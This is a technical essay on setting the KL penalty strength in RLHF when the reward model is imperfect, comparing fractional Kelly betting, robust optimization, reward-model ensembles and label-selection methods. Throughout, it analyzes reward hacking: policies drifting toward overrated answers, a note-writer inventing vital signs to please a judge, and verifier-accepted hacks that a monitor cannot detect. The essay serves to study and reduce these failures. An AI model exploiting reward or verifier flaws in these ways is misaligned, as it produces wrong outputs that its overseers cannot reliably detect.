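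Dannenberg also notes that if every asset's estimates are equally uncertain in relative terms, the correction changes only the total amount invested, but if some estimates are less reliable than others, the relative sizes of the investments change. Using a single β is like changing only the total, since it reduces the influence of every reward difference by the same factor. If a reward model is accurate on arithmetic and unreliable on poetry, shrinking its scores separately for each kind of prompt should do better than raising β for both.

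### Why half?

Half Kelly is a popular convention rather than a derived result. Under the shrinkage formula, one half is right only when the error variance equals the variance of the true edges. A preference for lower volatility doesn't single it out either. Rising and Wyner show that an investor who minimizes lost growth plus λ times the variance of returns should use a fraction of 1/(1 + 2λ), which is one half only if λ is one half. More broadly, Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) prove in *Optimal Betting* that every fraction below full Kelly maximizes growth under some limit on its variance, so choosing a fraction to reduce volatility amounts to choosing how much volatility to accept.

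Utility theory justifies fractional Kelly only approximately. *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility* shows that no utility function makes a fixed fraction of Kelly exactly optimal for every bet, though one with constant relative risk aversion comes close when the edge is small. For half Kelly, that function is −1/wealth. On an even-money bet with a 0.60 chance of winning, maximizing its expected value gives a stake of 10.1% of wealth, compared with 10% for half Kelly. With a 0.90 chance, it gives 50%, compared with 40% for half Kelly.

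Actual fractions vary widely. Ziemba and MacLean describe the economist John Maynard Keynes as roughly an 80% Kelly investor. They also describe an investment in which Mohnish Pabrai staked 10% of wealth when the Kelly stake was 97.5%. They consider a stake far below 97.5% appropriate, partly because the probabilities might be wrong. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) tested strategies on horse racing, basketball and soccer, and found that an adaptive version of fractional Kelly was a good choice across a wide range of settings. This is evidence for adjusting the fraction, not for one half in particular.

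*The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) derives one half of the Kelly stake as a limit under a set of assumptions about markets. Fitting models and searching among strategies both use up the information in past data, and an investor who uses more of it is more likely to have mistaken noise for a pattern. Li proves that an investor who has used a share κ of the available information should stake at most 1/(1 + κ) of the Kelly amount. This limit has the same form as the shrinkage formula, with κ in place of τ²/s². It falls to one half only when the investor has used all the information, and even then the appropriate stake may be smaller.

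Setting β to 2β₀ in training is the counterpart of betting half Kelly. The table compares this choice with β₀ and the best β under the Gaussian assumptions above. Net gains are shown as shares of the gain achievable with a perfect reward.

| r | Best β | Net gain at the best β | Net gain at β₀ | Net gain at 2β₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | β₀ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.2β₀ | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
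| 0.7 | 2.0β₀ | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 4.0β₀ | 0.25 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1β₀ | 0.09 | −9.11 | −1.78 |

Doubling β is almost exactly right when r is 0.7, and it loses little when the proxy is better than that. It gains nothing over the reference policy at r = 0.5 and does worse than the reference policy with a weaker proxy, though far better than trusting the proxy completely.

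## What does robust optimization say about how much error to guard against?

Fractional Kelly betting chooses the stake that does best on average over the possible errors. Robust optimization instead looks at the worst of them. The designer first lists the true rewards that seem possible, which together form an *uncertainty set* U, and then chooses the policy q whose lowest expected true reward over that set is highest:

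maximize over q the minimum over V in U of E_q[V].

Robust optimization requires no probabilities for the rewards in the set, but the resulting policy depends heavily on which rewards the set contains. In the three-answer example, the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the first two are exact and the long answer's true value lies within ρ of 3, so that its worst case is 3 − ρ. The robust policy always gives the long answer if ρ is below 2 and always gives the good one if ρ is above 2. The long answer is actually worth −1, so a designer who guards against an error of 1.9 gets a true reward of −1 on every output, while one who guards against 2.1 gets 1.

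The shape of the set matters too, because a set protects the designer only if it treats some answers as more doubtful than others. If all three scores could be too high by ρ, the worst case would lower every policy's value by the same ρ, and the best policy would still be to give the long answer, however large ρ was.

Choosing β for a KL penalty also implicitly chooses such a set, but the duality does not determine how large the set should be. Operations researchers and economists have proposed several ways to choose its size, most of them designed for errors that differ in important ways from a reward model's.

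### A budget for simultaneous errors

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) considers problems with many uncertain quantities, each of which could be off by up to a known amount. Protecting against all of them taking their worst values at once is safe but worsens the objective value, and they are very unlikely to do so if their errors are independent. The paper therefore introduces a *budget of uncertainty* Γ, the number of quantities that can take their worst values simultaneously. Setting Γ = 0 gives no protection, and setting Γ to the total number of quantities, n, gives full protection.

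To see how much protection a given Γ buys, suppose that each of n errors lies between −1 and 1, is independent of the others, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For any t > 0, the average of exp(t × error) is then at most exp(t²/2), so the probability that the errors sum to more than Γ is at most exp(nt²/2 − tΓ). This is smallest at t = Γ/n, where it equals

exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

The necessary budget thus grows only with the square root of n. Their example is a knapsack problem: choosing the most valuable load from 200 items whose weights can each be off by 10%. Protecting against about 37 weights taking their worst-case values lowered the value of the load by 1.5% and, by a sharper version of the bound, kept the probability of exceeding the weight limit below 0.6%. Protecting against all 200 lowered the value by 5.5%.

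This bound is unreliable for a training run because a reward model makes the same mistake on many prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the formula gives a budget of about 300 prompts to keep the risk below 1%. But if the reward model overrates confident detail and a tenth of the prompts invite that kind of answer, 1,000 errors occur together and the bound no longer holds.

The assumption that errors are equally likely to be positive or negative also fails, even for independent errors, because training selects answers with high scores. In the Gaussian case with a correlation of 0.5, three-quarters of any rise in the proxy is error. This problem is milder in a knapsack whose weights are noisy estimates, and much worse when an optimizer searches a huge space of possible answers. The budget is still useful for stating an assumption, such as "at most 5% of prompts have a seriously wrong reward", but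 the designer can't get the 5% from the probability bound.

### Models that the data can't rule out

Economists limit the set differently. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent describe a decision maker who distrusts a model and wants a decision rule that works well for a set of models around it. They use *detection-error probabilities* to keep that set reasonable. The decision maker should take an alternative model seriously if the existing data could easily have come from either model, but has little reason to fear one so different that the data would have been enough to tell them apart.

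Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, define the detection-error probability through a test between two models. The tester initially considers both equally likely, then picks the one under which the observed data are more probable. The detection-error probability is the average chance of picking the wrong model. It is 50% if the models are identical and approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart. To calibrate robustness, one chooses a level, works out the worst-case model at that level, and calculates how often the test would confuse it with the original model. The level is too high if the test would almost never confuse the two.

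In their simplest case, the alternative shifts the average of each observation by g standard deviations. With N observations, the detection-error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −g√N/2. They give these figures for 200 observations, or 50 years of quarterly data.

| Shift g | Detection-error probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 44.4% |
| 0.10 | 24.0% |
| 0.20 | 7.9% |
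| 0.30 | 1.7% |
| 0.40 | 0.2% |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that shifts somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect and a shift of 0.4 is easy to detect. Choosing the cutoff still takes judgment, but a 10% chance of confusing two models is easier to have an opinion about than a penalty coefficient.

The method carries over well to reward errors that affect common answers. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are long, and the designer wonders whether the proxy overrates long answers relative to short ones. The designer grades N answers, and other errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. By the same formula, a bias of 5.1/√N points has a detection-error probability of 10%. The designer should guard against biases of up to about 0.36 points after 200 graded answers, and up to about 0.036 points after 20,000.

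The method fails for answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose the proxy overrates a group of answers with total reference probability ε, by enough that a single graded example would reveal the flaw. A sample of N answers contains no such example with probability (1 − ε)^N, and the tester then has to guess whether the flaw exists. The detection-error probability is therefore (1 − ε)^N/2. With 200 graded answers, it stays above 10% for any flaw rarer than about 0.8%. This probability is the same whether the proxy overrates the answers by 5 points or 5,000, so the uncertainty set does not limit how much the proxy can overrate rare answers, and optimization moves the policy toward such overrated answers.

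If the designer can limit the size of the error in some other way, the number of graded answers can help set β. Suppose the maximum error is 5 points. Under the earlier rule for when a rare flaw takes over the policy's outputs, the rarest flaw that 200 graded answers would probably reveal takes over once β falls below about 1.04. With 10,000 graded answers, the threshold is 0.57. Grading 50 times as many answers therefore justifies reducing β only by about half.

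This problem is less serious in the economic setting because the decision maker's data come from the same economy the decision will apply to. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that they deliberately made their test too simple, since it compares only two models after a fixed amount of data.

### What a little robustness costs

A third approach calibrates caution by its effect on results. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study *distributionally robust optimization*, in which the uncertain object is a probability distribution. A decision maker has n observations, and an adversary can replace their distribution P with another distribution Q, but pays a price that rises with the divergence between the two. For KL divergence, the decision maker maximizes

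min over Q of { E_Q[f] + KL(Q‖P)/δ },

where f is the reward from the decision and δ is the amount of robustness. (A larger δ means more caution, because it makes the adversary's changes cheaper.) For small δ, this is approximately

E_P[f] − (δ/2) × variance of f under P.

A little robustness therefore acts like a penalty on variance. Their main theorem shows that, on new data from the same source, the variance of the reward falls in proportion to δ as δ rises from zero, while the loss in average reward is proportional to δ². The average also changes by an amount proportional to δ/n, which can be positive or negative and disappears as data accumulate.

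A small move away from the decision that maximizes average reward barely lowers the average, because the average is flat there. The same move can noticeably reduce the variance, which usually isn't flat at that point.

Their examples show how favorable this trade can be. In a portfolio of 10 industry funds estimated from 50 months of returns, a δ of 3 reduced the estimated variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, a δ of 0.2 reduced the variance by 33% and improved average performance by 1.1%. But choosing δ by average performance alone would have given δ = 0 for the portfolio, which provides no protection.

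Gotoh and colleagues also doubt a popular rule, which makes the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. Nothing connects those percentages to good decisions, and in the portfolio example the rule was very conservative. They instead resample the data many times, solve the problem at several values of δ for each resample, and test the solutions on the original data. Plotting average reward against variance then shows where extra caution gives up too much reward for the reduction in variance. For the portfolio, they judged a δ between 2 and 5 reasonable.

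They also describe a rule that starts from a target. The decision maker names the lowest acceptable reward and chooses the most robust decision whose worst case still reaches it. For a KL penalty, this means choosing the largest β at which the penalized score meets the target. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.178 gives β = 2, close to the best value. But a slightly higher target of 0.297 gives β = 1, where true reward is lower than before training. The rule lets the designer set a target instead of guessing the error, but the reward a designer wants is not evidence about the error.

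A little caution also sacrifices little in training, provided the objective is flat near its maximum. Expected reward is not, because it is linear in the policy's probabilities. If a policy always gives the long answer, moving a tenth of its probability to the good one lowers the proxy reward by 0.2 points. But the objective is flat near its maximum if divergence itself does harm, as in the comparison with Kelly betting. In that example, the true reward has variance 1 and each nat of divergence subtracts β₀ = 0.5 from the net gain. Reducing the optimization pressure by a tenth, by raising β from 0.5 to about 0.56, lowers the net gain only from 1.00 to 0.99 if the reward is exact. If the reward has independent error with variance 1, the same change raises the net gain from 0 to 0.18.

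When the proxy is wrong, caution can improve average true reward to first order, a larger benefit than the theorem implies. The theorem covers cases where the data are limited but come from the right source, so the unregularized decision is already nearly optimal on average, whereas a policy trained on a flawed proxy may be far from optimal.

The calibration method carries over less well. A designer could resample the human comparisons, train a reward model on each resample, and see how much the resulting policies vary, though each point on the curve would require several training runs. This would measure the error from having too few comparisons but miss any error that the comparisons share, such as the preference for copying among Ziegler and colleagues' labelers. Confidence sets have the same problem. As the number of comparisons n grows, their radius in KL divergence shrinks roughly in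 proportion to 1/n, so with enough comparisons the method leads to almost no caution, even though the systematic error is unchanged.

### Between the average and the worst case

Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, apply the worst-case approach to betting. Their gambler doesn't know the probabilities of each race's outcomes, and so chooses the bets that maximize the average logarithmic growth of wealth over those outcomes under the worst probabilities in a set. The problem is convex, and they show how to solve it for several kinds of set, including those that limit the KL divergence from an estimated distribution.

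Suppose the chance of winning an even-money bet is 0.60, give or take 0.05. The worst case is 0.55, so the robust stake is the Kelly stake for 0.55, which is 10% of wealth, or half the Kelly stake for 0.60. If the margin is 0.10, the robust gambler doesn't bet. A gambler who instead thinks 0.55 and 0.65 equally likely should still stake the full 20%. The robust rule subtracts a margin from the edge, so it rejects small edges entirely and barely reduces large ones, whereas shrinkage multiplies the edge by a fraction and never quite reaches zero.

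Sun and Boyd's example is a race with 20 horses and bets on which horses will finish in the first two. In the first set of possible probabilities, each outcome's probability can be up to 26% higher or lower than estimated, while the second set limits the overall distance between the probabilities and the estimates. The table shows growth per race.

| Bets | Estimated probabilities correct | Worst case, first set | Worst case, second set |
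| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly | 4.3% | −2.2% | −2.2% |
| Robust Kelly | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Robust betting gives up about half the growth in the expected case to turn a loss into a small gain in the worst case. Half Kelly on a single small edge gives up only a quarter, but the comparison is loose because robust betting can also shift money between horses. Sun and Boyd chose the sizes of the two uncertainty sets so that ordinary Kelly bets would lose 2.2% in the worst case of each. Their example therefore shows how much growth is given up to guard against a set of a given size, but not what size is appropriate.

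There are also options between the average and the worst case. Hahami and colleagues derive a corrected reward for an answer whose true value r is uncertain,

−k log E[exp(−r/k)],

from either a Bayesian or a robust starting point. With a very large k, this equals the average of r. As k approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible value. Suppose the long answer is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Its average is 1, but the corrected reward is 0.80 at k = 10, −0.33 at k = 1 and −0.93 at k = 0.1. On average it is as good as the good answer, which is worth 1 for certain, and any amount of pessimism makes it worse.

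If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the correction gives μ − σ²/(2k). The default sets k equal to the penalty coefficient β, so the designer doesn't have to tune a second number, and weakening the penalty increases the deduction for uncertainty. The correction helps only if the designer knows which answers have more uncertain rewards. If σ² is the same for all answers, the deduction is constant and doesn't change the policy.

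### Worst-case value or worst-case regret?

Guarding against the lowest possible reward can make a designer too cautious. If some possible reward makes every policy bad, the worst case may tell the designer little about which policy to choose. *Regret* measures how much a policy loses relative to the best policy the designer could have chosen with full knowledge of the true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes choosing the policy q that minimizes the largest possible regret,

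max over V in U of { max over b of E_b[V] − E_q[V] },

where b is the policy that would be best if V were the true reward.

Because users differ, the paper starts from distributions over rewards and limits their Wasserstein distance from the proxy, which measures how far reward values must move to turn one distribution into another. Expected reward depends only on the average across users, so for a single prompt, the set of allowed rewards reduces to those whose absolute errors, summed over the possible answers, are at most a budget D. This resembles Bertsimas and Sim's budget, except that it limits the total size of the errors rather than their number.

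With this set, the policy with the best worst-case value maximizes

expected proxy reward − D × (highest probability of any answer).

The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, because the adversary spends the whole budget on the most likely answer. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret instead maximizes

expected proxy reward − max over y of [R(y) − D·q(y)].

The penalty comes from giving high-scoring answers too little probability. The solution sets a threshold, gives each answer above it a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and adds the remaining probability to the top-scoring answer. As D grows, the threshold falls and more answers receive some probability.

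The table applies both rules to the three-answer example, for a long answer really worth 2 and for one worth −1.

| Budget D | Criterion | Long | Good | Ordinary | True reward if long is worth 2 | True reward if long is worth −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | Regret | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.83 | −0.67 |
| 6 | Value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
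| 6 | Regret | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.50 | −0.33 |

When the long answer is worth 2, the proxy exaggerates its value but ranks the answers correctly, and the regret policy does better than the value policy. The paper proves that whenever the true reward ranks answers in the same order as the proxy, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy at the same budget. When the long answer is worth −1, the proxy's ranking is wrong and the regret policy does worse. At D = 6, its true reward is below the reference policy's 0.08, even though the set contains the actual error of 4.

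This follows because regret counts missing a large gain as much as causing an equally large harm. The set with D = 6 also includes a world in which the proxy underrates the long answer, which is really worth 9. A policy that rarely gives that answer then has a regret of almost 9, although nothing bad has happened. Treating the two equally may be reasonable for a chatbot's style, but it is hard to defend where a bad answer could do serious damage and an ordinary one could not.

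Neither rule includes the reference policy. As D grows, both approach a policy that gives every possible answer the same probability, so a language model would produce gibberish. Actual training avoids this because it starts from the reference policy and uses only answers that the current policy produces.

### A correction to the reward

The paper's training algorithm adds a bonus to the proxy reward of each sampled answer. The bonus is larger for answers that score well but have a low probability compared with the others sampled for the same prompt, so training spreads its bets among the strong candidates. The budget for each prompt is

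base budget + α × KL(current policy‖reference policy),

because reward error is likely to grow as the policy moves away. The justification is an inequality that follows from the same identity as the duality between the KL penalty and an adversary. For any λ > 0, the average absolute error under the current policy is at most 1/λ times the sum of the KL divergence and log E_p[exp(λ|error|)]. The second term depends on errors under the reference policy, which the designer doesn't know, so the paper treats it as a constant and tunes α.

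In the experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters trained on rewards from a small proxy model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The comparison included PPO and GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives each method's gain over the starting model at its peak gold score, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gold gain | Proxy gain | KL (nats) |
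| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Reward-model ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret and value methods peaked at almost the same divergence and proxy gain, but the regret method's gold gain was nearly twice as large. This is good evidence that the choice of criterion matters. The regret method's advantage over ordinary training is smaller and depends on the implementation. A simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, peaked at 1.17, slightly below PPO.

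The method also requires measuring true reward or a substitute for it. The researchers set the base budget by comparing proxy and gold scores on a pilot sample, and tuned α and the other settings using a stronger reward model. A designer without a gold model would have to guess the budget, just as they would have to guess β.

The paper argues for this correction over a KL limit, which leaves the mistaken scores in place, and notes that recent large reasoning runs succeeded without a KL penalty. Its experiments don't test whether the correction works better, because the training objectives had no explicit KL penalty and the comparison included no tuned KL baseline.

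Correcting the reward did not remove the need to limit how far the policy moves either. The paper notes that all the methods can deteriorate after moving too far from the starting policy, so its second theoretical comparison considers only policies within a fixed distance of it. The guarantees depend on the ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability in the reward model's training data. For the value method, the shortfall from the best policy within that distance is at most 2ε times the largest such ratio under that best policy, where ε is the proxy's average error on answers like those in the data. The regret method instead uses a ratio based on the differences between competing policies' answer probabilities, so probability they share cancels out. This can make the bound much smaller, but it can also make it larger. If an answer has probability 0.0001 in the data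 and 0.5 under the best policy, the ratio is 5,000 for the value bound, and similar for the regret bound if a competing policy rarely gives that answer. At that ratio, even an ε of 0.001 allows a shortfall of 10 points.

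## How can the size of the error be estimated, and what if it cannot?

Setting the budget for the worst-case regret method required comparing proxy scores with gold scores on a pilot sample. The other rules for β need a similar estimate of the reward's error, and each way of measuring it misses some errors.

| Number a rule needs | How to measure it | What the measurement misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
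| Correlation r, or variance of the error | Grade a sample of reference outputs | Errors on outputs too rare to appear in the sample |
| Size and frequency of a rare flaw | Search for examples and grade them | Flaws that nobody thought to search for |
| Largest possible error | Take the largest error found so far | Any larger error elsewhere |
| Error from having too few comparisons | Train several reward models and compare their scores | Errors that all the models share |
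| Divergence at which true reward peaks | Grade outputs at several points in a training run | What happens later in the run, or under another training method |

Every row also treats the grader's verdict as the truth, so a mistake that the grader shares with the proxy never shows up.

Graded samples from the reference policy can be used to estimate the reward's error after light training, but not after heavy training. A designer could predict the average error after training by grading n reference answers and weighting each by exp(R/β), as in the formula for q_β. But as training gets heavier, a few high-scoring answers soon carry almost all the weight. If the proxy is normally distributed, the n weighted answers are only as informative as about n·exp(−2·KL) answers from the trained policy. Matching one graded answer from the trained policy therefore takes about 3 graded reference answers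 at 0.5 nats, 55 at 2 nats, and 163,000 at 6 nats, one of the targets Ziegler and colleagues used. Grading the trained policy's own outputs avoids this problem, but the policy has to be trained first.

### Disagreement between reward models

A designer with few labels can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measure uncertainty about each answer by the spread of their scores. A *distributional reward model* also measures this uncertainty, by predicting a range of possible rewards for each answer, such as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Training still requires a single number per answer, so the designer has to convert the distribution into a score.

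The corrected reward from the last section does this, and Hahami and colleagues derive it from a game over a single answer. An adversary replaces the designer's distribution P for the reward r with another distribution Q, paying β for each nat of divergence between them. The corrected reward is the lowest value of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖P) that the adversary can reach:

1. Let M be the average of exp(−r/β) under P, and let Q* be the distribution proportional to P·exp(−r/β).
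2. Writing out KL(Q‖Q*) and rearranging gives E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖P) = −β log M + β KL(Q‖Q*).
3. The last term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the corrected reward is −β log E_P[exp(−r/β)].
4. If r is normal, M = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the corrected reward is μ − σ²/(2β).

The formula in step 3 covers three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores. It approaches their average as β becomes very large and their minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals their average minus 1/(2β) times their variance, though designers who subtract a multiple of the variance usually tune that multiple instead.

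Suppose five reward models score the same answer 4, 4, 3, 3 and −1. The average is 2.6 and the sample variance is 4.3.

| β | Corrected reward, exact formula | Corrected reward, μ − σ²/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.39 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.70 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −18.90 |

An answer that all five models score at 1 keeps a reward of 1, so the disputed answer ranks above it at β = 2 and below it at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the variance formula gives the disputed answer a reward below −1, the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance formula as a default, because the rest of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a handful of scores than its variance is.

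A small ensemble of reward models gives only a rough estimate of the variance in their scores. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from K models is √(2/(K−1)), which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 models. Training also exploits this noise by favoring answers on which the models happen to agree.

The derivation doesn't settle whether uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami and colleagues also start from a Bayesian view with no adversary and get μ + σ²/(2β), which increases with uncertainty. A designer who only wants the highest average true reward should use μ alone, provided μ is right on average. The practical reason to deduct for uncertainty is that μ is probably too high on average for unfamiliar answers with high scores, because optimization selects answers that the models overrate.

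### What ensembles achieved

According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues (2023) introduced the three rules for language models, using ensembles of 3 to 10 members, and found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions for best-of-n and PPO, but warned that all members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. They also found that taking the minimum could do worse than averaging when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

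Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argued that an ensemble can make up for a weakness in the KL penalty. For a sampled answer, the penalty is β log[q(y)/p(y)], which is small or even negative while the policy still rarely gives that answer. If the reward model overrates the answer, the penalty does little at first to stop training from reinforcing it. The penalty grows as the answer becomes more common, so this weakness affects the course of training more than its end point. Zhai and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty and also subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward. To save computation, the ensemble's members shared one frozen model and differed only in small sets of added weights. The members turned out too similar to give useful estimates of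 uncertainty, so the researchers had to add a term to the training loss to make them differ more.

A newer comparison, *RewardUQ* (2026), tested four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian final layer. None was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the method, and larger models tended to be overconfident. The comparison used a fixed benchmark of answers and did not include reinforcement learning, so an estimate that is well calibrated on those answers may still be wrong on the answers a policy produces during reinforcement learning.

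### Errors that all the models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors an ensemble can detect. Suppose J judges each have error variance s², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of their average score has variance

s²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J],

while the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the judges from their mean, is

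s²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J.

When judges share errors, the variance of their average rises and their disagreement falls, so an ensemble can look most certain when its average is least reliable. In one set of tests, averaging four judges reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.56 between their errors. If each judge's error has variance s², the variance of the average is then 0.67s², and adding similar judges could not bring it below 0.56s². A designer who estimated this variance from the judges' disagreement, assuming independent errors, would get 0.11s², about a sixth of the actual value.

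The judges' scores alone aren't enough to estimate the error that all the judges share. Each score is the true reward plus that judge's error. If we add any quantity that varies from answer to answer to the true reward and subtract it from every judge's error, the shared error changes, but the scores and any statistic computed from them stay the same.

Someone therefore has to grade answers by another method, and the grader makes errors too. If a designer treats one stronger judge's grades as the truth, that judge's noise looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab measured their figure of 1.5 against a held-out judge, so it may be too low. In principle, a designer can solve this with two graders whose mistakes are unrelated. The designer measures the ensemble's errors against each grader and takes the covariance of the two sets of measurements, which cancels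 the graders' independent noise. But such graders are hard to find. Two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 with each other on grade-school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of combining five judges when picking the best of 32 answers to each math problem. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. Taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement and weighting the judges by their covariance each achieved 10.8%, which is indistinguishable from the average on so few problems. The best single judge achieved 7.5%. Across all possible panels, five judges beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to separate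 the rules. The results still suggest that having several judges matters more than the rule used to combine them.

Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on the error of the selected answer that needs only graded pairs of answers and a known range of scores. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, against an estimated error variance of about 0.02, so the bound ruled out no possible value of the error. They estimate that a useful bound would need around 100,000 pairs.

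### Buying labels where training will go

Dandapanthula and colleagues start from a fixed budget of true labels, used to correct a judge before training on it, and ask which outputs to label. Call the corrected reward r and the true reward h. The regret is the shortfall in the penalized objective, scored with h, from training on r instead of h. Their bound is

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) · C · Var(h − r),

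or half the optimization pressure times a coverage factor C times the variance of the remaining error, measured over the distribution that supplied the labels. The proof is short:

1. By the identity in the first section, the regret equals β times the divergence of the policy trained on r from the policy trained on h.
2. Blend the two rewards as (1 − t)r + t·h, and let q_t be the policy trained on the blend. As t goes from 0 to 1, q_t moves from the first policy to the second.
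3. The divergence equals 1/β² times the integral of (1 − t)·Var(h − r) over that path, with the variance taken under q_t.
4. Let C be the largest factor by which any q_t makes an answer more likely than the labeling distribution does. The variance under q_t is then at most C times the variance under the labeling distribution. The integral of (1 − t) is one half, which gives the bound.

Labeling reference outputs gives a small error variance but a large C. In the example, rare bad outputs have reference probability ε and the judge overrates them by 1 + γ, so the error variance over reference outputs is about ε(1 + γ)². But a policy that always gives bad outputs makes them 1/ε times as likely, so C can be as large as 1/ε. At that value, the product of the variance and C is about (1 + γ)² for any small ε, so making the flaw rarer lowers the measured variance without tightening the bound.

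Labeling also finds the errors too slowly. Suppose there are K different bad outputs, and each label corrects only the output it is attached to. Finding all K takes on the order of K log K draws even from the best labeling distribution, and about 1/ε times as many from the reference policy. With K = 100 and ε = 1%, that is roughly 460 draws from the best distribution and 46,000 from the reference policy.

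*Envelope sampling* chooses the labeling distribution that minimizes the worst possible C. It takes the highest probability that any plausible policy gives each answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The plausible policies are those trained on any reward within a set distance of the judge. In practice, the designer trains a policy on the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps its rarer answers more often than its common ones. The designer must therefore make an assumption about the size of the error before measuring it, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that designers usually can't verify that assumption. A wrong guess does less damage here than in a rule for β, because it affects only which answers get labeled.

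In the clinical experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored them for completeness. The judge gave credit for vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, even invented ones. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the true reward in place of physicians. Another model, given just eight graded notes, rewrote the judge's rubric, and the note-writer then trained on the revised judge. The table shows results after 128 updates, averaged over three runs.

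| Source of the eight graded notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Reference policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The second experiment used the trivia questions described earlier, where training on the uncorrected judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still 33.5% after 256 labels on reference answers, but 2.1% after the same number on envelope answers. Labeling every right and wrong answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference policy.

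Much of this benefit comes from simply labeling samples from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge, which alone reduced the trivia error to 4.8%. In the clinical task after 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs with reference labels, compared with 4 with envelope labels and 1 with labels on samples from the judge-trained policy. The envelope did clearly better only in simulations where the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts. There, the judge-trained policy concentrated on the most overrated output and hardly ever produced the others, so labeling its samples corrected only the error on that output.

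When a judge *underrates* ordinary answers, reference samples are still the right ones to label, because training moves the policy away from those answers. A designer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect could label some samples from the reference policy and some from a policy trained on the uncorrected judge, but that mixture also failed in the simulations with several unequal errors.

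### When the error can't be learned

Sometimes the reward is the only label available. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze this case for pass-or-fail checkers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Their checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They ask what one could learn about the hacks from a complete record of training, including every prompt, answer, reward and gradient.

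It reveals nothing that would support a guarantee. Take any way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong, and swap the two groups. The checker gives the same rewards as before, so with the same random choices, training produces the same record at every step. Three limits follow:

- A monitor that sees only the record raises an alarm exactly as often when hacks exist as when every accepted answer is right.
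- Any method of labeling an accepted answer as right or wrong is mistaken at least half the time under one of the two divisions, even if the designer knows that hacks exist.
- No adjustment to training can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer right answers, since an update that does the first under one division does the second under the other.

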